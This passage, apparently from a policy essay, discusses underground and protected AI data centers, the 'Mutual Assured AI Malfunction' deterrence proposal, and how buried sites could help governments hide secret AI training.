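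Companies have not changed much yet, and few are building underground. In August 2026, Amazon and Microsoft still planned to open data centers in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year, and Microsoft was going ahead with a 200-megawatt site in Abu Dhabi. But OpenAI had not signed a lease for the large complex planned there. Some companies may decide that building elsewhere is the cheapest protection.

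Governments could have a stronger motive than companies to hide AI training. Hatz summarizes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, who suggest that rival powers could deter each other from seizing a decisive lead in AI if each could attack the other's critical AI infrastructure. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that expected such attacks would want to bury or scatter its chips, and its rivals might take that as preparation for a race.

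If protected data centers become common, secret ones will be easier to hide. A government that already buries its data centers for protection would pay little extra to bury a secret one, and outsiders would have less reason to suspect the digging. At Kumchang-ri, American analysts mistook empty tunnels for a nuclear site. With AI, they could make the opposite mistake and take a secret training site for an ordinary buried data center. Governments could reduce that risk by declaring where their buried data centers are, since a declared site would still protect the chips inside.
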